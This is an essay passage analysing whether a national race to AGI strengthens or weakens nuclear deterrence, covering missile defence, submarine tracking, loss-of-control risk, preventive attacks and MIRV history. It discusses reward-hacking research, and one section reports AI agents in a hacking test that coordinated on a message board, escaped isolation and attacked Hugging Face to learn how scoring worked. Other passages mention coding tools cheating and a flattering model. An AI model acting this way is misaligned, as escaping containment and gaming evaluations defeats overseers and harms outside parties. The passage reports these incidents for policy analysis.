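Better AI could shorten the delay and reduce the number of interceptors needed against Topol missiles by about a third. Stein and colleagues warn that a delay of only 15 seconds would leave people no time to decide, and that the system might shoot at a peaceful space launch. A rival could more than cancel the gain by building missiles that burn faster.

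These numbers also change the cost-exchange ratio. If Russia added one Topol to a group launching from the same area, the United States would need about 510 more interceptors to be sure of a shot at it. At Pimpale's price of $100,000 each, the interceptors would cost $51 million, while the missile in his example costs $1 million. Real intercontinental missiles cost tens of millions, so the true ratio might be closer to even.

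But a shield that follows a disarming strike has to stop only the missiles that survive the strike. On the same assumptions, 100,000 interceptors would allow one shot at each of almost 200 Topols launched together. At 100,000 dollars apiece, they would cost 10 billion dollars, which a superpower could easily afford. So the shield is much more plausible as the last stage of an attack than as a defence against a full arsenal.

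The low price is still doubtful. Stein and colleagues put the commercial price of a SpaceX launch at about 4,200 dollars a kilogram, so 100,000 dollars would put only 24 kilograms into orbit, and launching a 500-kilogram satellite would cost about 2 million dollars. About a fifth of the satellites would also need replacing each year. Launch prices may fall a lot, but Stein and colleagues think Russia and China could already easily obtain effective countermeasures. Winter-Levy, who recommended a paper on this contest by the physicist Laura Grego, told 80,000 Hours that the side firing the missiles has the advantage because it can attack from unexpected directions or target the defences themselves.

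A desperate state might not need missiles to deter an enemy. Goldstein and Salib describe a threat to detonate a hidden stockpile at home. If the stockpile were large enough, the explosions could cause a nuclear winter, and no missile shield could prevent them. But an enemy might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would kill much of the state's own population.

### When one side moves faster than the other can adapt

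These possible advantages matter only if a state can use them before its rival responds. Suppose a new weapon takes *F* years to enter service, and the rival notices it after *N* years and then needs *C* years to put a countermeasure in place. If *N* + *C* is greater than *F*, the rival is vulnerable for *N* + *C* − *F* years.

For example, a shield that takes five years to build, becomes obvious after one and takes three to counter creates no period of vulnerability. A breakthrough in analysing radio intercepts might enter service six months after work starts, stay secret until the two-year mark and take another year to counter. The rival would be exposed for two and a half years. Good AI helps a defender mainly by reducing *C*, though many countermeasures need no advanced technology. Spies can reduce *N*.

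The American pursuit of Soviet submarines is the best historical example of such a gap. In the 1960s, most Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. Long and Green describe how the US Navy listened for them with a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS, which used a layer of the deep ocean that carries sound for hundreds of miles. SOSUS showed roughly where a Soviet boat was, and a quiet American submarine then followed it, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with boats they were trailing at least three times.

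The Soviets reduced the danger in the 1970s with Delta-class submarines, whose longer-range missiles could hit the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. The Americans responded with ships towing long sonar arrays, sensors they could deploy quickly, and reportedly taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt comfortable that the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

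Outside experts had largely missed this. The physicist Richard Garwin called it "inconceivable" that anyone could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. A navy that could track today's submarines would have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the reassuring public studies of them deserve some scepticism.

Even so, the Soviet Union kept its deterrent. Its submarines were sometimes exposed, but by then it also had many missiles in hardened silos that could launch within minutes in a crisis. Long and Green take no position on whether an American strike could have succeeded at any point. An attacker can disarm a country with several kinds of nuclear forces only if all of them are vulnerable at the same time.

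### Whether destroying most of an arsenal is enough

The lower the standard for success, the more likely AI is to meet it. If an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of China's roughly 620 warheads, about 62 would remain. A missile defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let about six through.

Most academic strategists would think even six explosions enough to deter an attack, and they expect attempts to reduce that number to destabilise relations between the two sides. Supporters of damage limitation would count the cities saved as a success. The goal of destroying 50 to 75 per cent of Soviet mobile missiles suggests that American planners valued partial success.

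Damage limitation could also matter without a war. In a crisis where each side takes nuclear risks to pressure the other, a government that expects to lose six cities can take greater risks than one that expects to lose 60. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that supporters see damage limitation as a way to make American threats more credible. A state could therefore lose some bargaining power long before a rival could disarm it completely.

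Fearon thinks leaders would rarely see enough benefit in a deliberate first strike to justify the risk, even if their chances of success had improved. That seems right in peacetime but is less certain in a war, when a leader who expects a nuclear attack anyway may prefer to strike first. So AI is more likely to weaken deterrence somewhat than to abolish it. The insurance argument is mostly about abolition, since a weakened deterrent would still prevent conquest.

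### How likely a disarming advantage is

These writers mostly don't give probabilities. Fearon considers it unlikely that AGI would make an attacker highly confident of success. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the second most common is to assume it will be able to do anything. Pimpale calls a disarming strike a realistic possibility for a state with a large AI lead. Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to a lone American superintelligence. That estimate is about what China would believe, so it can't be used as the probability that deterrence would actually fail.

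The evidence suggests that the risk of AI breaking a nuclear deterrent differs by country. A disarming advantage looks very unlikely against a state that has varied forces and AI within about a year of the leader's, as the United States does today. It is a serious possibility against a state with few weapons and AI several years behind, especially in a fast takeoff. The United States would have to lose much of its arsenal and fall years behind in AI to be in that position.

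### How large a lead an attacker would need

Pimpale says that the smaller a state's AI lead is, the harder it will be for that state to disarm a rival. He estimates that the United States currently leads China by about seven months, and that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build a working first-strike force. If both countries kept improving at the same rate, then seven months into the American project China would have AI as good as the system the project started with. China could use that AI to design countermeasures during the remaining 17 to 53 months. The same would be true for the United States if China were seven months ahead.

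How much a lead of several months matters depends on how fast AI improves. If progress were very slow, a state seven months behind would have nearly the same abilities as the leader, but in a fast takeoff the leader's systems might be far more capable. Even then, the leader would have to build and launch the satellites, unless it could disarm its rival with better software and its existing weapons.

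China's existing weapons would not be enough to destroy the US nuclear deterrent. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos, and an attacker would usually aim at least two warheads at each to be reasonably sure of destroying it. That would take about 800 warheads, which is more than China has, and attacking bomber bases and submarines would take additional weapons. Much more accurate missiles or new non-nuclear weapons could reduce the number of warheads needed, but China would probably have to build a lot of new hardware, which the United States could see.

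Russia and the United States have far larger arsenals than China. Pimpale cites a 2006 study by Lieber and Press that modeled an American strike on Russia using 2,890 warheads against 799 targets. A sudden improvement in software is therefore more dangerous if the United States has it than if China does, though American advocates of racing usually fear the opposite.

Theft makes large leads harder to keep. Pimpale suspects that AI companies have similar abilities largely because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs. Governments may stop this once they treat those secrets as a matter of national security. If they succeed, a leader could get much further ahead, and being first would matter more. If they fail, a state worried about being disarmed could get much of the protection it needs by copying the leader's AI, without paying to be first.

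Even a large lead in AI may not become a military lead. Fearon argues that turning a brilliant design into a working force requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. The biggest advantage may go to the state that reorganises its defence industry best, which depends more on its government than on its AI. Pimpale thinks a slower race would favour China because of its industrial capacity. The United States could therefore reach AGI first, and China could still deploy more of the resulting weapons.

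### Being first or staying close

The technical evidence mostly supports staying close to the leader. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that in many areas a defender doesn't need to be at the technological frontier to protect its forces. Pimpale is much more worried, but he also thinks the danger comes from the gap between the two sides. His favourable cost-exchange ratio disappears if the second state also uses AI to make its missiles and decoys cheaper.

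An advocate of racing can reply that nobody can aim for a close second place, because governments don't know exactly how good a rival's secret models are. A state that tries to stay six months behind might discover that it is two years behind, or that a takeoff has begun and six months is too far behind. Trying to be first provides a margin for error.

This is the best reason to think racing would help. It is most persuasive if AI improves very quickly, secrets don't leak, and the leader can find a way to disarm its rival without building much. If any of these conditions fails, a close follower should usually have time to protect itself.

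A state can also gain a margin for error without developing AI faster, by spying on its rival, keeping more submarines at sea, or holding spare computing power for an emergency. Racing is justified only if it is better than these alternatives, and being first would not by itself make a country's submarines harder to find.

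## How much racing adds to the risk of losing control of AI

A state that races to AGI has less time to make its AI safe, so it is more likely to lose control of what it builds. Losing control means that humans can no longer direct or stop powerful AI systems, and in the worst case humanity would die out. It would probably begin with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that such a system may learn to seek power and resources because these are useful for almost any goal.

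### Total risk and added risk

A state deciding whether to race as insurance should count only the risk of AI catastrophe that its own racing adds. Critics of racing often cite the total risk, but much of that would remain if the state held back, because others would still be building AI.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives an example that shows how far apart the two can be. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He supposes that the chance of human extinction is:

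- 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first.
- 60 per cent if its rival does.
- 10 per cent if neither rushes.

With these illustrative numbers, the total risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country races and wins, whatever the rival would have done. If your country holds back, the risk is 10 per cent if the rival also holds back and 60 per cent if it rushes ahead. Racing therefore adds 40 percentage points in the first case and removes 10 in the second. If *q* is the chance that the rival rushes when your country holds back, then holding back carries a risk of 10 + 50*q* per cent, so racing raises the risk unless the rival is at least 80 per cent likely to rush.

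Even this calculation favours racing, because it assumes that your country always wins and that only the winner's AI is dangerous. Carlsmith points out that two countries' attempts at alignment might fail separately. If both built superintelligence and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would fail would be 80 per cent. By racing, your country would then add 20 percentage points to the risk, even against a rival that was certain to rush. If the two attempts always failed for the same reasons, racing would add nothing.

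### How speed uses up the safety margin

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses a simple model to explain why speed matters. A developer has a safety range, which is the most capable AI it could build and use safely, and a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has built or used. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range.

To keep the frontier of AI capabilities within the safe range, a developer needs safety research to extend that range, risk evaluation to measure how close the frontier is to the limit, and enough restraint to stop before crossing it. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it with, and the patience to wait until the way is clear.

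Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the model to show how racing reduces safety. They suppose that a racing developer moves twice as fast. Each generation of AI then lasts half as long before a better one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to learn from it. Less safety work gets done by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

This could turn a safe project into an unsafe one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each new generation adds 10 points of capability and that safety research raises the safe level of capability by 1 point a month. A careful developer spends 12 months on each generation, and a racing developer spends six.

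| Generation | Capability reached | Safe level at the careful pace | Safe level at the racing pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| First new one | 110 | 122 | 116 |
| Second | 120 | 134 | 122 |
| Third | 130 | 146 | 128 |

The careful developer's margin grows from 10 points to 16. The racing developer builds the same systems, but the third is 2 points beyond what the developer can handle.

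How much risk racing adds depends on how hard the safety problem is. With these numbers, both developers would be safe at the third generation if research raised the safe level by more than about 1.1 points a month, and both would be in danger if it raised the level by less than about 0.56. Racing changes the outcome only between those rates. It should therefore add little risk if alignment is easy, or if it is hopeless at any realistic pace, and the most if alignment is hard but solvable with a few more years of work.

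The example also assumes that racing doesn't change how much safety research gets done each month. A racing government could double the research budget and, in this model, fully make up for the lost time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead expect racing to reduce safety research, because competition encourages developers to put their people and their AI to work on capabilities. More money also wouldn't give legislatures more time to pass laws or governments more time to negotiate with each other.

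Racing also makes risk evaluation less useful. If a test shows that a model is dangerous but the developer feels unable to stop, the developer can do little with the result. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests. Other methods, such as restricting and monitoring AI systems that might be misaligned, work only up to a certain level of capability, so they also rely on someone being willing to stop there.

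### Evidence that competition makes developers less careful

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI companies are already cutting corners. His best evidence is the time they allow for outside testing. In 2025 they typically reported allowing a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months.

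Brundage accepts that better testing by companies explains some of the change. But if better testing were the whole explanation, companies should also be fixing more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools cheated on coding problems.

According to Brundage, the 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state that the company may relax its safeguards if others do. This doesn't prove that any of them has done so, but it does mean that one careless competitor could lower everyone's standards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite reports that OpenAI broke a promise to give 20 per cent of its computing power to its superintelligence alignment team, which it disbanded in 2024.

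In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", but thinks companies can also push each other to act more responsibly. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He runs one of the competitors, so he has an interest in believing this. His admission that being ahead "also accelerates the field" is more persuasive because it counts against his own company's strategy.

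This evidence is mostly about companies competing for customers, which they would do even if no government wanted to race. A racing government can add to the pressure on developers by scrapping safety rules or telling them to hurry. It could also reduce the pressure by merging the leading companies into one national project, which would no longer have to beat American rivals to market. So the evidence supports the claim that competition makes developers less careful, but it doesn't measure how much a national race would add.

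### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into computer systems. It meant to isolate the AI agents taking the test from each other and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

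*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report describes one from late June, when a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test but decided they did not need to stop it. In early July they found that agents had taken over an internal system, and they closed the gaps they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents broke out by another route the next day. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

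In Carlsmith's terms, OpenAI's risk evaluation partly worked, but its restraint failed. The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can have misaligned systems, see some of the signs and carry on, but much weaker evidence that racing was to blame. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, and a company with no competitors could also misjudge warning signs. To blame racing, critics would need to show that OpenAI continued its tests because it feared falling behind.

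The damage was small, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. In September 2026 Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He also said that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If he is right, developers have had a warning that did little harm, and a race would leave them less time to learn from it.

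### What the risk estimates measure

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). His estimate is one of the most prominent recent ones, but it is a personal view, and experts disagree widely.

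Surveys include many more people but go out of date quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 leading experts, who in aggregate gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this to happen much sooner.

The survey, led by the researcher Katja Grace, also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median was 10 per cent, even though the second outcome is only one way for the first to happen and so cannot be more likely. Different groups answered the two questions, and the wording evidently mattered a lot. The answers show that many researchers take the risk seriously, but they are not precise measurements.

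More importantly for the insurance argument, these are estimates of total risk, which already include the effect of whatever racing the forecasters expect. To work out how much risk racing adds, a government would need two estimates from the same person, one for a world in which it races and one for a world in which it doesn't. Someone who gave 10 per cent for the first and 7 per cent for the second would put the added risk at 3 percentage points.

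Racing cannot add more risk than the total risk of losing control when the state races, so someone who puts that total at 1 per cent must put the added risk at 1 percentage point or less. But a high total doesn't prove that racing adds much. Hubinger's estimate is compatible with racing adding a lot of risk or almost none.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about half a day at most per week of delay. This is one of the few attempts to measure what a single developer contributes.

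The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods while they wait, and then train a better model when they start. Anthropic's competitors are also close behind. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The same reasoning should apply in reverse. A developer that started one training run six weeks early would probably bring dangerous AI forward by days rather than weeks. Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut the risk of losing control by 5 percentage points. Losing three days of preparation would then add about 0.04 points to the risk. So an advocate of racing can fairly object when critics treat every acceleration by one company as a large step towards disaster.

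But the estimate only measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, and the delay could reduce risk in other ways. If Anthropic uses the time to improve alignment and security, as it intends, its next model will be safer even if dangerous AI arrives at almost the same time.

A state also has much more influence than a single company. A government that decides to race may remove restrictions on all its developers, direct money and chips to them, and provoke its rival into doing the same. In the AI Futures Project's model, rules that stop companies from using their newest models for AI research cause months of delay. At 5 points of risk a year, a government that scrapped a rule causing a five-month delay would add about 2 points, roughly 50 times the effect of the three-day change.

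### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that racing could make AI safer by giving a country a large enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage and work on alignment. A two-month lead would be too short for this.

Whether this works depends on how the rival responds. Suppose a leading state would reach dangerous AI in four years and its rival in four and a half. By racing, the leader could get just short of that point in three years, then stop. If the rival kept to its original pace, the leader would have 18 months to study systems close to the dangerous level, instead of six. The total time before dangerous AI would still be about four and a half years, since in both cases the leader could wait until its rival was about to reach it.

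If the rival reacts to the race by arriving a year earlier, the leader again has only six months at the dangerous stage, and it has lost a year of preparation. The leader's deadline is the rival's arrival, and racing does not delay that. Export controls on chips might delay it, and a state can use them without speeding up its own AI. If spies steal the leader's best model, the rival could arrive almost at once.

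Carlsmith calls this strategy "burning a lead" and makes a similar objection. A lead provides only as much time as the gap between the two sides, which may be short if everyone speeds up to gain one. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the usual American lead of no more than 6 to 12 months would provide one year at best. That is far less than the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

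The leader would also have to stop when it was closest to winning, without knowing the exact size of its lead. Most Manhattan Project scientists kept working after they learned that Germany had no bomb. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up time for safety, but the delay lasted only six weeks, and Anthropic kept doing research.

### Whether safety research needs more advanced AI

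Advocates of racing can also reply that slowing AI development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to take this reply seriously. Results from weak models may not apply to stronger ones, so researchers need advanced systems to study. Advanced systems could also do much of the safety research themselves, an approach Carlsmith recommends in another essay, *AI for AI safety*.

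The first reason is less convincing than it used to be. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models could not yet act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers already have plenty to study and would benefit from more time.

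The second reason is harder to answer. If the next generation of AI could do a decade of safety research in a month, delaying it would hold back a lot of that work. But the same AI could presumably also speed up development of its successor, and a racing developer would be under pressure to use it for that. Carlsmith, who strongly supports using AI for safety research, says the time available still matters when AI does most of the research. Even if AIs do research ten times as fast as humans, halving their time halves what they get done.

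So this reply supports building systems that are good at safety research, then slowing down to use them. It supports racing only if each new generation helps safety research more than it helps capabilities research, and if developers use it that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even with better alignment, people could still hand over power to obedient AI systems bit by bit, because anyone who refused would fall behind.

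### If a less careful rival might win

The best safety argument for racing is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it should be somebody careful. In Carlsmith's example, racing lowers extinction risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is certain to rush. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that most of the dangers remain if only the rival races.

However, the state must still be more careful than its rival after it starts racing. If cutting corners raised its own risk from 50 to 60 per cent, it would lose the whole benefit. Each government is also likely to overestimate how careful it is compared with the other, and they cannot both be more careful.

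Poor security could also remove the benefit. Brundage cites experts at RAND who believe AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. He warns that thieves might use stolen AI more recklessly than its developers would. A careful country that raced ahead with weak security could therefore help a careless rival get dangerous AI sooner.

A state can also help its rival keep control of its AI. Brundage observes that neither the United States nor China has anything to gain if the other's AI escapes human control, so each has a reason to share safety methods. Carlsmith notes that a developer can keep publishing safety research even after dropping out of the race. Sharing research would not help if the rival ignored it, and some of it might also make the rival's AI more capable.

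Racing could therefore reduce the risk of losing control if the rival is almost certain to rush, is clearly less careful, and cannot steal the leader's work. A government that is unsure about any of these conditions should expect racing to add to the risk, although nobody has yet reliably estimated by how much.

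## How racing could raise the risk of nuclear war

Racing to AGI could lead to nuclear war even if every AI system did what its developers wanted. A state that expected to lose the race might attack its rival's AI facilities while it still could. A state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might prepare to fire at the first sign of attack, and a false alarm could then start a war. Both dangers could arise even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, because governments can panic about weapons that would not work.

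### Attacking a rival's AI facilities

A preventive attack is one made to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, ask whether AGI would tempt states to make one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in which they list what matters most:

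- The kind of shift in power that leaders expect.
- How well an attack would work.
- How much it would cost.
- Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders saw a 50 per cent chance that the United States would reach AGI and dominate them, and a 40 per cent chance that an attack would prevent this. Attacking would cut the risk of domination by 20 percentage points. If attacking also added a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, it would make sense to them only if they thought domination was more than half as bad as nuclear war. An attack that only delayed the American project by a few months would be worth much less. But if they thought war was coming anyway, attacking would add less risk and look more attractive.

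Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes some sense, because a state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, while a state trying to stop it would have to decide whether to risk war based on a forecast.

An advocate of racing can use this finding to argue that coming second is dangerous, because the winner might bomb the runner-up's data centres. But China can draw the same conclusion about an American victory, which gives it more reason to race or to attack early.

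In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, examines how states could prevent such attacks. The targets could include data centres, chip factories, power stations, AI models and researchers, and the weapons could range from missiles to malware. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither of those two countries has nuclear weapons.

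A threat to retaliate in kind might not deter a state that was losing the race, because it might gladly lose its own data centres to destroy the leader's more valuable ones. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and carrying out that threat could start a larger war. Covert sabotage is even harder to deter, because the attacker may expect to escape blame. Mueller thinks large attacks are the easiest to prevent, since their consequences are obvious, but warns that a small war can grow into a big one.

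### Reasons to expect restraint

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing the rival's data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state for doing something that looks harmless.

China might also prefer to let the United States build AGI first. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China spies on American developers, copies what they build and uses it more effectively. Bombing the laboratories would then destroy the research China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

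These reasons for restraint would weaken if AI started improving very quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. The warning in *Qiushi* suggests that Chinese leaders may already take that possibility more seriously than they once did.

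Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about what AGI can do matter more for peace than its actual capabilities. He compares a China facing decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, whose government entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He therefore advises the country leading in AI not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. The US government has only limited influence over such claims, because AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate to attract investment.

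An OpenAI paper on international security describes military science advancing so fast that, before the last Columbia-class submarine is deployed, it passes the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. OpenAI wants policymakers to prepare for this, but a Chinese admiral could read the paper as a forecast of what American AI will do to Chinese submarines.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a trap for people who advise governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI might become are more likely to consider attacking, but those who don't will do less to prevent losing control of it. Honest advice still seems better, since leaders would otherwise find out eventually and might then have to decide in a hurry.

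States can also discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a broader version, in which the United States concentrates on surviving the transition to AGI, whoever develops it first. But data centres that can survive an attack would weaken the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues want to use as a deterrent.

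Racing adds to the risk of nuclear war by giving the rival less time to adapt and more evidence that the leader wants to dominate it. Holding back would not remove that risk. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, so American restraint might do little to calm Beijing at first.

### Nuclear forces on a shorter fuse

A government that feels vulnerable can plan to fire its missiles before an incoming attack destroys them. This policy, called launch on warning, makes a disarming strike much harder but gives leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

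On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right, as the system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. An officer who feared an AI-designed attack would find it harder to reason like this, because such an attack might well start with something small and strange.

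Fear can make a false alarm more convincing even if the sensors don't change. Suppose the sensors give a convincing false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never miss a real attack. If leaders think there is a one-in-10,000 chance of attack on any given day, an alarm will seem about 9 per cent likely to be real. If a crisis and rumours about the rival's AI raise their estimate to one in 100, the same alarm will seem about 91 per cent likely to be real. The numbers are illustrative, but a mistaken belief about AI could contribute to a nuclear war in this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that nuclear powers will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

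Moving weapons has a similar drawback. If a state sends its mobile launchers out of their garrisons and extra submarines to sea, those weapons are more likely to survive an attack, but a state planning its own attack would do the same. A rival that sees the launchers leave may put its own forces on alert, which would seem to confirm the first state's fear of being attacked.

A state that expects to lose its leaders or communications might let junior commanders fire without orders, or hand part of the decision to a machine. Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, gives some evidence for this. Russia reportedly still has its semi-automatic Perimeter system, and in 2022 North Korea declared that an attack endangering its nuclear command system would trigger a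 strike "automatically and immediately". Some American analysts want the United States to build its own AI-enabled "dead hand".

The United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. But the article cites a warning from Herbert Lin of Stanford University that such promises are vague and may not cover the assessment of early-warning data. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system had mistaken clouds for missiles, a human would still have made the decision. Rendall and colleagues add that an adversary could manipulate such systems, and that leaders might trust them too much in a crisis.

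Fearon doubts that AGI will make a disarming strike possible, but even he accepts part of this argument. In a footnote to his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he allows that advances in missile defence or targeting could lead to more nuclear arms racing and to dangerous changes in how states deploy and control their weapons. The evidence that deterrence will probably survive is therefore only partly reassuring, because a state could keep its deterrent by making it much easier to set off.

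AI could also make nuclear forces safer. It might reduce false alarms, and the Modern War Institute article suggests that AI-generated decoys and deception could discourage first strikes, because no attacker would trust its information about the enemy. Better sensors and decoys are useful even to a state that isn't racing. But racing leaves less time to test new warning systems or agree on rules for using them.

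### A crisis over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the United States might defend the island. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. If the winner of the race will dominate the loser, control of the chip factories matters far more to both sides, so both would bid higher in Fearon's auction.

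If China blockaded Taiwan, American leaders might fear losing the chips they need to stay ahead in AI, while Chinese leaders might see a last chance to slow the United States before its AI became unbeatable. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan either side might attack the other's AI industry to coerce it or weaken its military, even if AI had not caused the war. A strike on data centres that seemed reckless in peacetime would be a smaller step once the two countries were fighting.

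American forces might also bomb Chinese radars, communications and missile bases to protect their ships. Some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so Beijing could mistake an attack on them for the start of a disarming strike. If Beijing feared that American AI had already found its submarines, it would be more likely to disperse its nuclear launchers or prepare to launch on warning. American satellites would detect some of this activity. Each government could then reasonably believe that the other was about to use nuclear weapons.

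Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that secret cyberattacks could damage one side's forces without its knowledge. Both sides could go to war thinking they had a good chance of winning.

A race could also make both sides more careful with Taiwan, since a war might destroy the chip factories they want. But this protection is weaker if one side depends on the factories more than the other. A state that is behind and already cut off from the best chips might be willing to see the factories destroyed.

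### How multiple warheads turned insurance into a threat

The United States has insured its deterrent against a new technology before. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union began building missile defences around Moscow. The Pentagon responded by deciding to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, so that Soviet interceptors would have more to stop and American retaliation would still get through.

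In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in 1966, Robert McNamara recommended multiple warheads for the Poseidon missiles on 31 submarines and for 400 land-based Minuteman missiles. He wrote that the United States could not be sure the Soviets wouldn't build a very heavy missile defence, which he thought would cost them about 25 billion dollars over five years. He wanted to hedge against a worst case in which they also had accurate multiple warheads of their own, which he called "unlikely, but possible".

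The evidence of a nationwide Soviet defence was weak. In another draft memorandum, McNamara wrote that American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the Tallinn network was meant to stop missiles or bombers. He concluded that the United States had to plan as if the Soviets would defend their major cities against missiles by the early 1970s. Tallinn turned out to be a defence against bombers.

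McNamara knew that the Soviets would react to American weapons. He opposed a large American missile defence because the Soviets would add missiles until the United States was no safer. He also observed that they seemed to see American forces as a first-strike threat and were already hardening and dispersing their missiles. But he saw their need to protect themselves from accurate American warheads as an advantage, because it would leave them less money for offensive weapons.

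Multiple warheads could penetrate defences, but they could also destroy enemy missiles in their silos. According to a declassified American paper published by the National Security Archive, they would help with both tasks and raise the number of warheads on American missiles from 1,400 in 1966 to more than 4,000 in 1972 without any new launchers. CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America’s ICBMs* states that the Navy originally wanted them for attacking Soviet forces. Insurance was therefore only part of the American motive, and Soviet planners could not reliably tell how large a part.

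In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites. This removed most of the danger that multiple warheads were supposed to insure against, but the United States kept deploying them, as it had since 1970. A separate agreement signed at the same time froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads per missile. The Soviets deployed their own multiple warheads in the mid-1970s.

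To see why this made silos more vulnerable, suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and one aims two warheads at each of the other's silos.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Enemy silos destroyed | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 3 | 667 | 1,000 | 333 |

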